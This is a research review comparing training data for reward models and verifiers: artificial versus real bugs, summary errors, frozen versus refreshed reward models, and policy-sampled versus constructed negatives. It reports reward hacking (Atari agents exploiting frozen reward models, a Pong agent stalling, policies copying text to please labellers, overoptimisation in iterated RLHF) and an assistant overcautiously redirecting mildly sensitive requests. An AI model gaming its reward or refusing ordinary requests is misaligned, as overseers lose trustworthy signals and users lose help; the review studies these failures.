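Training on artificial errors can fail to transfer to real ones even when both involve the same small edit. An off-by-one error can occur when a programmer writes `<=` instead of `<`, so that a loop runs once too often. Sellik, van Paridon and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Off-By-One Mistakes*, changed one comparison in each of about 836,000 Java methods and trained detectors to distinguish the altered methods from the originals. On new artificial bugs, 85% of the best detector's warnings were correct (its precision), and it caught 85% of the bugs (its recall). On 41 real off-by-one bugs and their corrected versions, its precision fell to 56% and its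 recall to 46%. With only 41 bugs these figures are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. At the payments company Adyen, the detector flagged 36 methods, and none turned out to contain a bug.

The researchers noticed that their detectors often wrongly flagged `<=` and `>=`, which programmers use less often than `<` and `>`. Random edits frequently turn a common operator into a rarer one, so a detector can do well on artificial bugs by flagging the rarer ones. Contractors who favour certain kinds of edit could create a similar shortcut.

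The detectors in both experiments learned about code almost entirely from the training examples. A current reward model starts as a language model already trained on huge amounts of code, including real bugs, so it may depend less on such clues. The low scores from 2021 are therefore poor predictors of how a current reward model would perform.

### Errors in summaries

Summarisation research is closer to the reward-modelling problem, because the errors to detect come from a model. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compares models' factual errors with two sets of constructed ones. A program made the first set by swapping names, numbers and pronouns in people's summaries, or by negating a sentence. For the second, a model paraphrased people's summaries, and the researchers took its tenth-best version because they expected it to contain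 more mistakes.

Models' errors depended heavily on their training data. BART, a leading model at the time, was trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and 60% of its errors added information that wasn't in the article. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, where summaries stay closer to the original wording, rarely added information. They more often garbled events while shortening or merging sentences. One summary said that two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", although they were in hospital after a trip there.

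Detectors trained on constructed errors scored over 90% on new errors of the same kind. The best detector scored 77% on summaries by CNN/Daily Mail models, but those tested on summaries by XSum models scored only 51% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Wrong labels in the training data may explain part of the XSum failure. The construction methods assume that people's reference summaries are correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that 75% of those in XSum are noisy or contain factual errors, so the detectors probably learned from many bad summaries labelled as good.

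Goyal and Durrett then trained detectors on 2,000 XSum summaries, mostly written by models, in which people had marked the errors. The same models had written most of the test summaries, so the training errors were close to policy-sampled negatives. Accuracy on XSum rose to 78.7%. The detailed marking contributed a lot to this result, since detectors trained only on whether each summary was right or wrong reached at most 70.9%. On CNN/Daily Mail, where the summaries came from other models, the detectors trained on XSum summaries scored no more than 55.9%, far below the 77% reached with errors constructed from CNN/Daily Mail articles.

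In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of labelling and error source separately. They had five T5 models summarise news articles, and a much larger model, FLAN-PaLM, judged whether each summary agreed with its article. They compared this dataset with one made by Falsesum, which removes phrases from people's summaries and has a model fill the gaps with false content. Each set had 100,000 examples, and the researchers added the same general-purpose training data to both. They scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random accurate summary above a random inaccurate one. On articles from CNN/Daily Mail, which had also supplied the training articles, detectors trained on either set scored about 88%. On BBC articles, detectors trained on the models' summaries scored 86.0%, compared with 75.4% for those trained on Falsesum's.

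But Falsesum's labels were also worse, because some of its edits don't make a summary false. Gekhman and colleagues had FLAN-PaLM relabel the Falsesum examples. In another run, they kept the models' summaries but flipped labels at random until they were about as unreliable as Falsesum's. The table gives average scores over the whole benchmark, first for an 11-billion-parameter detector and then for a much smaller one.

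| Source of the summaries | Less accurate labels | FLAN-PaLM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| People's summaries, edited by Falsesum | 80.8 / 73.5 | 85.3 / 78.9 |
| Models' summaries | 85.5 / 79.1 | 86.4 / 81.9 |

Switching to models' summaries improved the larger detector by 4.7 points with less accurate labels, but by only 1.1 points with FLAN-PaLM's labels. The smaller detector gained 5.6 and 3.0 points, respectively. The gains with less accurate labels may be too high, since random labelling mistakes often do less damage than Falsesum's systematic ones.

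Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the source of the summaries and the accuracy of the labels matter about equally. That is true for a developer who starts with edited summaries and poor labels, because fixing either problem brings a similar improvement. A developer who already has good labels gains much less from switching to models' errors, especially with a large detector.

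## What happens when the policy changes and the reward model does not?

The policy's errors change during training, so a reward model trained on an early batch can become less accurate at judging later ones. For example, if ChatGPT's early failures on the /safedir task teach a reward model to favour `commonpath`, training may produce more functions that use it without first following links. The developer can freeze the reward model and accept that risk, or label some of the policy's new answers and retrain it.

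Experiments since 2017 mostly favour retraining. They are much less informative about whether people could write the new errors instead.

### Frozen reward models in games

The early experiments used games and simulated robots, where a known score serves as the gold reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents with a reward model that learned from comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. To test the parts of their method, they had a program pick the better clip by the gold reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes. Normally, new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour throughout training. In one variant, they collected every comparison at the start, before the agent had learned anything.

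This variant did poorly, although it had the same number of comparisons on the robot tasks (700) and nearly as many on Atari games (5,000 instead of 5,500). In Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Its reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An untrained player wins very few points, so the early clips probably contained little evidence that winning a point is good.

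In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) first trained an agent and a reward model together on nine games, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They then froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The new agent benefited from all the earlier feedback from the start, but nobody labelled its own play.

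The frozen reward model didn't give significantly better results in any of the nine games, and it gave much worse results in three: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, the new agent found loopholes, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed. The frozen model had learned from another agent's errors, which were other-model negatives for the new agent. Although both agents played the same games and learned by the same method, the new one exploited mistakes in the reward model that the earlier feedback hadn't corrected.

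When feedback continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw the game score drop temporarily in some runs while the predicted reward rose, but they found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Their explanation is that once an exploit becomes common in the agent's play, it appears in the clips and the annotator can mark it as bad. The evidence for these exploits is weak in places because the published training curves show one run per game.

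### Fresh labels for language models

Results for language models were less consistent. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. In the offline version, people labelled only the starting model's summaries. In the online version, they labelled new summaries throughout training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Each version used 60,000 labels.

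The paper's results table shows that people preferred the online policy's summaries for 64% of the Reddit posts and 65% of the news articles, although its introduction gives 71% for Reddit. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story cheerfully or descriptively, people preferred the online policy's continuations in 50% and 52% of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that these tasks needed very little data, and 5,000 labels were enough for either version.

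Chance could explain much of the summarisation result. On Reddit posts, a policy trained online with 30,000 labels beat the one trained with 60,000 by 60% to 40%. Differences between runs may therefore be nearly as large as the apparent benefit of fresh labels.

Labelling fresh answers also couldn't correct the labellers' own habits. The online policy learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers used it as a quick check. People preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries for 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers noticed the problem too late, partly because continuous labelling made quality control harder. They recommended working in batches instead, by labelling some answers, training a reward model,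 freezing it while the policy trains, and then labelling a batch from the new policy.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built a 52-billion-parameter assistant at Anthropic in rounds. In each round, they used their best policies to collect new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They collected data from several versions of the policy at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers more alike.

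Their controlled experiment is the best evidence for using fresh samples to train a reward model for a large language model. They trained one reward model on about 44,000 comparisons from the base dataset, most of them between answers from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained the other on the same number of comparisons, so dataset size can't explain any difference, but split them evenly between the base dataset, best-of-n answers and answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the mixed-data reward model. But they ran each condition only once, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of best-of-n answers from that of the newer policies.

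Meta refreshed its reward models on a larger scale for *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches and training five successive versions of the chat model. Before each new round of training, the team gathered comparisons of answers from the latest versions, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on answers unlike its training data. The paper cites earlier research for this claim and doesn't test it by comparing a stale reward model with a refreshed one. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) offers some support. In its experiments, reward models lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts and lost more on unfamiliar answers.

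Lower accuracy on new answers doesn't prove that a reward model is stale, however. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model trained on all their data, including the newest. It ranked 74% of pairs correctly in the base test set, 70% in the best-of-n set and 67% in the set from the newest policies. They concluded that better answers are harder to tell apart. Touvron and colleagues observed the same difficulty on their helpfulness test, where the reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs when one answer was significantly better, but on only 55% when the difference was negligible or uncertain. To measure staleness, a developer has to compare how an old reward model and a refreshed one score the same new answers.

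Leading laboratories seldom publish details of how they update the reward models behind their products. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) noted in *RLHF Workflow* that outside developers couldn't obtain all the data and training details behind the Claude and Llama 2 results. The laboratories' research is more open, but the methods it describes may differ from those used for products.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared several schedules for updating the reward model and policy. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of human labellers. Their offline method collects every comparison from the starting policy. A periodic method trains a new reward model and policy after every 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons. Their online method updates both models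 after each batch of 64.

The full version of the online method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. Fresh sampling accounts for an unknown part of this gain, because the full version also estimates how uncertain the reward model is and chooses more informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods collapsed after a number of batches despite frequent updates, and that adding a small positive constant to each of the policy's training signals prevented the collapse. Since the constant changes how the policy learns, a stale reward model was probably not the only cause.

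### Four rounds with a known gold reward

Refreshing the reward model repeatedly could eliminate overoptimisation, or the policy could find a new weakness after every round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, investigated this with models small enough to run many times. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their main reward model had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and tools for simulating human feedback, provided the gold reward.

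In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose between each pair of answers. A new reward model learned from these choices, and the policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. The researchers measured the gold reward every 300 steps on 2,000 new instructions. They ran four rounds and repeated most configurations eight times with different random seeds.

They compared three ways of carrying the data forward:

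| Training data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1,000 | Much better than round one |
| A sample from every round | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest round only |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best, especially at a KL divergence of 50 to 200 |

For this comparison, the policy restarted from its original starting point before each round. With the first-round reward model, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 and eventually became negative. With all three refreshed reward models, it stayed positive. A divergence of 200 reflects a lot of optimisation. Bai and colleagues typically stayed below 100, although figures from such different models aren't strictly comparable.

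The row for the newest round best isolates the effect of fresh data. Its reward model had no more comparisons than the first-round model, and the policy started from the same place. The main difference was that a trained policy had written the answers, so they included errors that optimisation had already made common. This fits the regret bound's emphasis on answers written after training. Because the policy was about to restart, these were errors it might make later in training, not its current ones. This configuration had only four runs instead of eight.

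Pooling probably helps mostly because it provides a larger dataset. A sample drawn from all four rounds had the same variety as the pool but only a quarter of the data, and it did little better than the newest round alone. Wolf and colleagues link this to an earlier finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that more training data reduces overoptimisation. The study lacks a control reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, which would show how much extra data helps without any refreshing.

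Even so, a developer who has paid for old labels has little reason to discard them. Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels for their Atari reward models, to give new behaviour enough weight, but in Wolf and colleagues' experiments old comparisons didn't outweigh the new ones. Keeping them does make each round of reward-model training more expensive.

Combining the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling their training data. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights gave no consistent improvement over using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, combining scores came close to pooling by the fourth round.

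Refreshing the reward model also didn't reliably repair a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting partway between the old policy and the new one steadily raised the average reward, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Returning to the original policy was safest, but it discarded what the policy had learned.

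For most methods, the gains diminished after three rounds, and every method still showed some overoptimisation after four. Refreshing the reward model might in principle reach a stable point, where a new reward model trained on the optimised policy's answers would match the old one. Wolf and colleagues point out that the known guarantee for this requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning generally doesn't meet that condition, because a slight advantage in score can change the policy a lot.

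These models are very small by current standards, and each reward model was trained on at most a few thousand comparisons. Larger reward models did better in this experiment, and Bai and colleagues also found them more robust. A current reward model may therefore lose accuracy more slowly as the policy changes, but current policies may also be better at producing outputs that it wrongly scores highly.

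### From stale model errors to human-written ones

These experiments compared newer model outputs with older ones, and other things often changed as well. None of them compared the policy's errors with errors that people wrote.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed along with the age of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, early or continuing labels | Simulated labeller, approximate number of labels | Skill shown in the better clips as well as the worse ones |
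| Ibarz and colleagues, frozen or continuing feedback | Games, learning method, maximum number of labels | Whether the reward model was fully trained at the start |
| Ziegler and colleagues, offline or online | Starting model, 60,000 labels | Quality control of the labels |
| Bai and colleagues, base data or mixture | Number of comparisons, training settings | Prompts, quality of the preferred answers |
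| Touvron and colleagues, successive versions | No controlled comparison | Amount of data, reward model and policy |
| Wolf and colleagues, first or newest round | Number of comparisons, starting policy, gold reward | Quality of both answers in each pair |

The most important confounder is that fresh sampling adds new positives along with new negatives. When an improved policy writes both answers in a pair, the preferred one may be better than anything in the old dataset. Bai and colleagues expected their method to help for this reason. Their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and they attributed this to a lack of very good answers in the training data. The improvement they found may come as much from the better positives as from the policy's latest mistakes.

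An earlier failure in the same project shows that a supply of bad answers isn't enough. To teach harmlessness, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two replies. The reward model learned what to avoid from this data, but the data contained few thoughtful responses to dangerous requests. Many policies then gave exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They proposed asking crowdworkers to pick the best reply instead.

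New labels can also improve a reward model just by adding data, as the pooling results suggest. But it is possible to update a reward model on the policy's new answers without collecting new labels, as *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does.

Old model outputs are also an imperfect substitute for human-written errors, because people can write mistakes that an early policy almost never makes. Someone who knew Pong could have recorded a long rally in which neither side scored and marked it as worse than winning a point, which might have prevented the failure that Christiano and colleagues saw. The loopholes in Hero and Private Eye would probably have been harder to anticipate, because they depended on what a particular reward model had failed to learn.

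The evidence is therefore strongest against human-written negatives that a developer collects once, before training, because such a set, like an old batch of samples, doesn't change when the policy does. The evidence is weaker against errors that people write after examining the latest policy, such as copies of the new `commonpath` mistake in other functions. The refresh experiments give no reason to think that training on those errors would fail.

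Llama 2's training data provide a little evidence that errors from other sources can be useful alongside fresh policy samples. The public datasets available to Touvron and colleagues included about 1.1 million comparisons from two collections of online forum posts, where people had written both the preferred and the less preferred answers. The researchers combined samples from the public datasets with their own comparisons, saw no harm from doing so, and thought the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit. They report no separate result for the forum posts, and a less popular post isn't necessarily wrong. Their experience supports adding human-written answers to a regular supply of new policy samples, but doesn't show that those answers could replace the samples.

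## What do direct comparisons of policy-sampled and other negatives show?

While the refresh experiments varied the age of the policy's outputs, other studies compared verifiers trained on the policy's own failures with verifiers trained on another model's failures or on constructed ones. In tests on image captions and robot control, the policy's own failures usually produced the better verifier. For coding agents, the policy's failures and another model's were almost equally useful, and a mixture did best on most measures.

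### Edited captions or the policy's own mistakes

Li and colleagues tested their hypothesis that the policy's own errors make better negatives. They trained the same kind of reward model, a single linear layer on a frozen Qwen3-VL network, on two kinds of pair. For the first kind, a program edited web captions, usually by changing a colour, number, size or position. For the second, they sampled 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-VL policies with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, and paired an answer that passed an automatic check with one that failed. About 30% of the resulting 3,462 pairs were captions, and the rest were answers to questions about images.

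They then used the reward models to choose captions by best-of-16. They scored the chosen captions with CHAIR, here the share that mention at least one object missing from the picture. The table averages four tests of 500 captions each.

| How the caption was chosen | Captions with a missing object |
|---|---|
| The policy's default caption, without sampling | 37% |
| Random choice from 16 samples | 39% |
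| Reward model trained on edited captions (8-billion-parameter network) | 40% |
| Reward model trained on the policy's failures (2-billion-parameter network) | 32% |
| Best possible choice from the 16 samples | 8% |

Training on the policy's failures reduced the rate by 5.1 points compared with the default caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1), and by 7.6 points compared with the model trained on edited captions. However, the networks differ in size, and the choice of edits also matters. A reward model trained only on the easiest edits to see did 3.8 points better than the one in the table. If both figures cover the same captions, better constructed negatives would close half of the 7.6-point gap.

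The training pairs came from the same pools of captions as the test, which may have inflated the result. Li and colleagues therefore trained another reward model without any pairs from one of the two caption sets. On that set it still beat the default captions by 4.1 points, compared with 6.3 for the model trained on all the pairs. The 4.1-point margin is the better estimate for new prompts, although even this model had trained on captions of similar photographs.

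Two further tests help to explain why training on edited captions helped so little. In the first, the researchers added captions with a single planted error to the policy's samples. Every reward model scored the original higher than its altered copy at least 93% of the time, but the models trained on edits couldn't identify the most truthful of 16 ordinary captions. Comparing a caption with its altered copy is easier because everything except the error is the same.

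In the second test, the policy wrote the captions and the program introduced errors into them. The reward model was trained with the policy's original captions as positives and the altered ones as negatives, but it performed no better than chance. Training on text in the policy's style was therefore not enough. The successful reward model also had an automatic check that its positive captions were good, and the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of that check from that of using real errors.

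The choice of score favours training on the policy's own failures. Li and colleagues used CHAIR both to label the training captions and to measure the result. CHAIR counts only objects from a fixed list that a caption mentions but the image does not contain. About two thirds of the edits instead changed a colour, number, size or position, so the edited captions mostly trained the reward model on errors that CHAIR does not count. A reward model could also lower the CHAIR score by choosing captions that mention fewer objects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a reduction in mentions of absent objects, and that measuring accuracy more generally would need another score.

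On question answering, the reward model trained on policy-sampled pairs was only about as good at selecting answers as the 8-billion-parameter model trained on edited captions, even though 70% of the policy-sampled pairs came from this task.

The researchers repeated the comparison with Qwen-Image, a model that generates pictures. It made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and an object detector checked whether each picture had the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. A picture chosen at random passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing with a reward model trained on 3,000 pairs of the policy's passing and failing pictures raised this by 5.4 points (95% interval 0.5 to 10.3). Reward models trained on about 1,200 constructed pairs raised it by 2.5 points. The difference between the two gains is about five pictures, so it could easily be chance, and the larger training set may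 also have helped.

### Why benchmark scores can point the other way

The reward model that chose the best captions was the worst at judging other models' answers. It scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 answer pairs, while the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models trained on edited captions scored 66.9% and 68.2%, respectively. It did score slightly higher on the reasoning part of another benchmark, 53.9% against 53.3%, although the paper's abstract says that it scored lower on every reward benchmark.

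Li and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the errors in each test. Benchmark pairs contain other models' answers with errors that annotators selected, and these errors resemble the program's edits more than the policy's failures do. A developer who chose between the two reward models by benchmark score would repeat the mistake of the developer in the earlier worked example, who tested only on human-written errors.

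Two sets of constructed negatives can produce reward models that score about the same on one benchmark but have different strengths on another. Li and colleagues ranked their edits by how much each one lowered the score from CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image. They trained one reward model on the quarter with the largest drops and a second on a quarter with almost no drop, using 15,000 pairs for each. On the categories of Multimodal RewardBench that they used to compare reward models, the first scored 60.3% and the second 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench, the first did better on hallucination questions, which test for invented content (78.4% to 72.0%), and the second did better on reasoning questions (63.4% to 56.8%).

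CLIP reads only the beginning of a long caption, and 43% of the edits came after the part it reads. The second reward model's training data came from these pairs, so the two models' training errors may differ as much in location as in visibility. People who insert errors could easily introduce a similar bias, for example by changing the first sentence more often than the last.

The paper also compares constructed negatives (edited captions) with other-model negatives from RLAIF-V, a public dataset of answer pairs made with AI feedback. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, the linear layer scored 57% to 58% on the selected Multimodal RewardBench categories after training on edited captions and 54% after training on RLAIF-V. Training the whole network on RLAIF-V raised the score to 61%. The linear-layer comparison isn't entirely fair, because the edited captions contained about 2.4 times as much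 text as the RLAIF-V answers. It also relies only on benchmark scores, which didn't predict how well these reward models chose captions.

### Another robot's failures

The caption experiments compared natural errors with artificial ones. In *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, Attarian, Vyse and colleagues (2026) used only natural failures and changed only which policy produced them. They trained two policies to control simulated robots by imitating people's demonstrations. One policy learned from six operators of varying skill, and the other from a smaller set of demonstrations by skilled operators. Both attempted Transport, in which one robot arm passes a hammer to another, and Square, in which a robot fits a square part onto a peg.

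The researchers trained each verifier on about 6,000 attempts by a policy, and the simulator recorded whether each attempt succeeded. One type of verifier, a classifier, predicted whether an action belonged to a successful attempt. These verifiers resemble process reward models because they score single actions, but their training labels describe only the outcome of the whole attempt.

Attarian and colleagues used the verifiers for best-of-10 action selection and for gradient guidance, which adjusts an action during generation to raise the verifier's score. The table gives success rates for the classifier, in per cent.

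| Policy and task | No verifier | Own failures, best-of-10 | Other policy's failures, best-of-10 | Own failures, guidance | Other policy's failures, guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-skill policy, Transport | 56.6 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 64.7 | 13.6 |
| Mixed-skill policy, Square | 78.2 | 86.0 | 79.8 | 85.5 | 56.4 |
| Skilled policy, Square | 90.7 | 94.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

On Transport, the mixed-skill policy improved with a verifier trained on its own attempts. The skilled policy's verifier gave it no benefit in best-of-10 and severely reduced its performance under guidance. The skilled policy also did worse with the mixed-skill policy's verifier. Its success rate fell from 81.1% to 79.4% with best-of-10 and to 27.9% with guidance.

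A shortage of failures doesn't explain this. A policy that succeeds 81% of the time fails in only about 1,100 of 6,000 attempts, which could make its verifier worse at recognising failure. But the mixed-skill policy fails in about 2,600, and the verifier trained on its attempts still harmed the skilled policy. The source of the attempts evidently mattered, although the attempts differed in their successes and the situations each policy reached as well as in their errors.

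The results on Square are less clear. The skilled policy improved from 90.7% to 93.7% with the other policy's classifier, and to 94.4% with its own. The margins of error are one to two points, so the 0.7-point difference between the classifiers could be chance. The three-point improvement is less likely to be chance, although it is the best of four results with that verifier data.

A second type of verifier, which estimates how soon an attempt will succeed, produced two more near-ties on Square under guidance. The mixed-skill policy reached 82.1% with the other policy's verifier and 81.7% with its own, while the skilled policy reached 92.8% with the other's and 93.4% with its own. Attarian and colleagues conclude that other policies' data are unsuitable for improving a policy this way. That conclusion is too strong for Square, where both policies may often fail in similar ways, such as by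 slightly misaligning the part. On Transport, the policies have more opportunities to move differently, so one policy's failures may be less informative about the other's.

The same study tested V-GPS, an existing verifier trained on a large, general collection of robot data. On 11 simulated household tasks, V-GPS reduced the average success rate of a policy called π0.5 from 25.5% to 17.2%. Best-of-10 selection with a verifier trained on the policy's own attempts raised the policy's success rate from 25.5% to 56.3%. V-GPS learned by a different method and had probably never seen those tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of error source. But it shows that a large, general dataset can be a poor substitute for a few thousand attempts by the policy on the relevant tasks.

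### Constructed failures that helped several policies

In a different kind of robot task, constructed failures worked even for policies the verifier had never seen. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026) trained a verifier for simulated household robots that choose high-level actions, such as finding a tennis racket or picking up an apple, while a separate system carries out the movements. OpenAI's o3 model rewrote successful attempts to include mistakes, such as taking the wrong object, choosing the wrong place or trying to pick something up before finding it. It also explained why each action was right or wrong.

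The verifier then chose from 16 actions that the policy proposed at each step. Average success rose from 65% to 71% on one set of tasks and from 44% to 49% on another. When the same network chose without this training, success was 64% and 44%, so sampling more actions alone didn't produce the improvement. The 3-billion-parameter verifier also raised the success rate of a 72-billion-parameter policy from 30% to 38% and that of a 38-billion-parameter policy from 24% to 35%.

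However, on tasks that described objects by their appearance, success fell from 48% to 41% for the policy with the same base model as the verifier. Singhi and colleagues compared the verifier with no verifier and with an untrained one, so their results show that constructed failures can help, but not whether they work better than the policy's own.

The difference from the Transport result probably comes partly from the kinds of actions involved. A person or a language model can easily describe what is wrong with fetching a sponge when someone asked for sports equipment, but would find it much harder to describe, or deliberately reproduce, every slight movement that causes an arm to drop a hammer. Human-written negatives are more likely to work for errors like fetching the sponge, because the rule that makes the action wrong applies to any policy.

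### Coding agents and the case for mixtures

Coding agents provide the closest comparison with the /safedir task, although they work on whole projects instead of single functions. In an early experiment, reported in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected agents' attempts to fix problems in public Python projects. They recorded all the agent's commands and edits in each attempt and used tests to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

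Pan and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the policy. They trained verifiers on its own attempts, on attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or on both. The policy solved 20.6% of the 500 test tasks in a single attempt. When a verifier chose from eight attempts, the version trained on both sources reached 27%, while the version trained only on the other models' attempts levelled off at around 22%. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement from adding the policy's own attempts as moderate. A perfect verifier would have reached 37.8%.

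The amount of data may explain some of this. The policy's own set had 875 successes and the other models' set had 443, and each set had as many failures as successes. If every verifier was trained on all the available attempts, the mixture was about three times as large as the other-model set. That difference could matter a great deal at this scale. In later work on the same problem, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) found in *SWE-RM* that verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 attempts could choose worse solutions as the number of candidates grew.

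Shum and colleagues compared the three kinds of data for two stronger policies, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max, with Claude Sonnet 4 supplying the other-model attempts. They tested each verifier on 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks and used three measures. AUC, also used in the summarisation study by Gekhman and colleagues, measures how well the verifier ranks successes above failures. Calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's predicted success rates and the actual ones, so lower is better. The third measure is the percentage of tasks solved when the verifier chooses from all 32 attempts.

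| Policy | Training attempts | AUC | Calibration error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Own | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% |
| Flash | Other model's | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% |
| Flash | Mixture | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% |
| Max | Own | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Max | Other model's | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Max | Mixture | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

Flash and Max each solved only two more tasks out of 500 when the verifier was trained on their own attempts instead of Claude's. Without a verifier, Flash solved 51.6% of the tasks and Max 67.0%, so Claude's attempts provided most of the available improvement for both. The robot result on Transport was very different. Coding agents often work with the same tools and tests, and a verifier that is already competent with code may be able to apply what it learns from one model's failures to another's.

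For Flash, the mixture gave the best result on all three measures. For Max, it gave the highest AUC, but the policy's own attempts gave better calibration, and the mixture solved the fewest tasks. The mixture's advantage on AUC is more convincing than the differences in tasks solved, because AUC uses all 16,000 attempts, while those differences depend on a handful of tasks.

The choice of programming tasks and the ratio of successes to failures affected AUC more than whether the attempts came from the policy or Claude. Switching between the policy's attempts and Claude's shifted AUC by 0.007 for Flash and 0.001 for Max. Changing only the set of tasks shifted it by up to 0.038 for either policy, and changing the ratio, with the total amount of data fixed, shifted it by up to 0.027 for Flash and 0.021 for Max. Two successes for every failure generally worked best, so collecting as many negatives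 as possible may be the wrong priority.

In the same paper's reinforcement learning experiments, two verifiers gave nearly equal improvements when choosing from several attempts, but training became unstable and collapsed when one of them was used as the reward. That verifier had learned only from another model's attempts, while the successful one had learned from a mixture. The unsuccessful verifier's training data also had four failures for every success and tasks from one collection, while the successful one's had two successes for every failure and tasks from several collections. The experiment therefore can't show whether the collapse came from using only another model's attempts or from one of the other differences.

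Mixing the policy's attempts with another model's could plausibly help even if the dataset stays the same size. The policy's attempts cover its common errors, and the other model's attempts add errors that the policy rarely makes now but could make often after more training. As long as each model supplies both successes and failures, the verifier also can't separate good attempts from bad simply by recognising which model wrote them.

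Variety alone may not be enough. Pan and colleagues' set from other models combined GPT-4o and Claude and produced the weakest verifier, but it was also the smallest set. Comparing a mixture from two other models with an equally large mixture that includes the policy's own errors would test whether those errors are necessary.

Li and colleagues tested training on two kinds of negatives in succession. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained only on 2,400 policy-sampled pairs scored 61.6% on VL-RewardBench. The edited-caption model of the same size scored 68.0%, and training it further on those 2,400 pairs raised its score to 69.0%. Adding the policy's errors didn't reduce benchmark accuracy in this case, but the score doesn't show whether the combined model also chose better captions.

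### The comparisons side by side

The training errors in all of these experiments came from policies, other models or programs, not from people. People wrote captions, demonstrated successful robot movements and supplied software tests. The two summarisation studies discussed earlier, also included in the table, have the same limitation.

| Study and task | Negatives compared | Outcome | Winner |
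|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, captions | Policy-sampled, constructed | Missing objects after best-of-16 | Policy-sampled |
| Li and colleagues, image questions | Policy-sampled, constructed | Correct answers after best-of-n | About equal |
| Li and colleagues, generated pictures | Policy-sampled, constructed | Pictures passing the check | Policy-sampled, but could be chance |
| Li and colleagues, VL-RewardBench | Policy-sampled, constructed | Accuracy on other models' answers | Constructed |
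| Attarian and colleagues, Transport | Policy-sampled, other-model | Successful attempts | Policy-sampled |
| Attarian and colleagues, Square | Policy-sampled, other-model | Successful attempts | Usually policy-sampled, with three near-ties |
| Pan and colleagues, coding | Policy-sampled, other-model, mixture | Tasks solved from eight attempts | Mixture |
| Shum and colleagues, coding | Policy-sampled, other-model, mixture | AUC | Mixture |
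| Shum and colleagues, coding | Policy-sampled, other-model, mixture | Tasks solved from 32 attempts | No consistent winner |
| Singhi and colleagues, household tasks | Constructed, no training on failures | Successful attempts | Constructed |
| Gekhman and colleagues, summaries | Other-model, constructed | ROC-AUC with equally good labels | Other-model, by 1.1 to 3.0 points |
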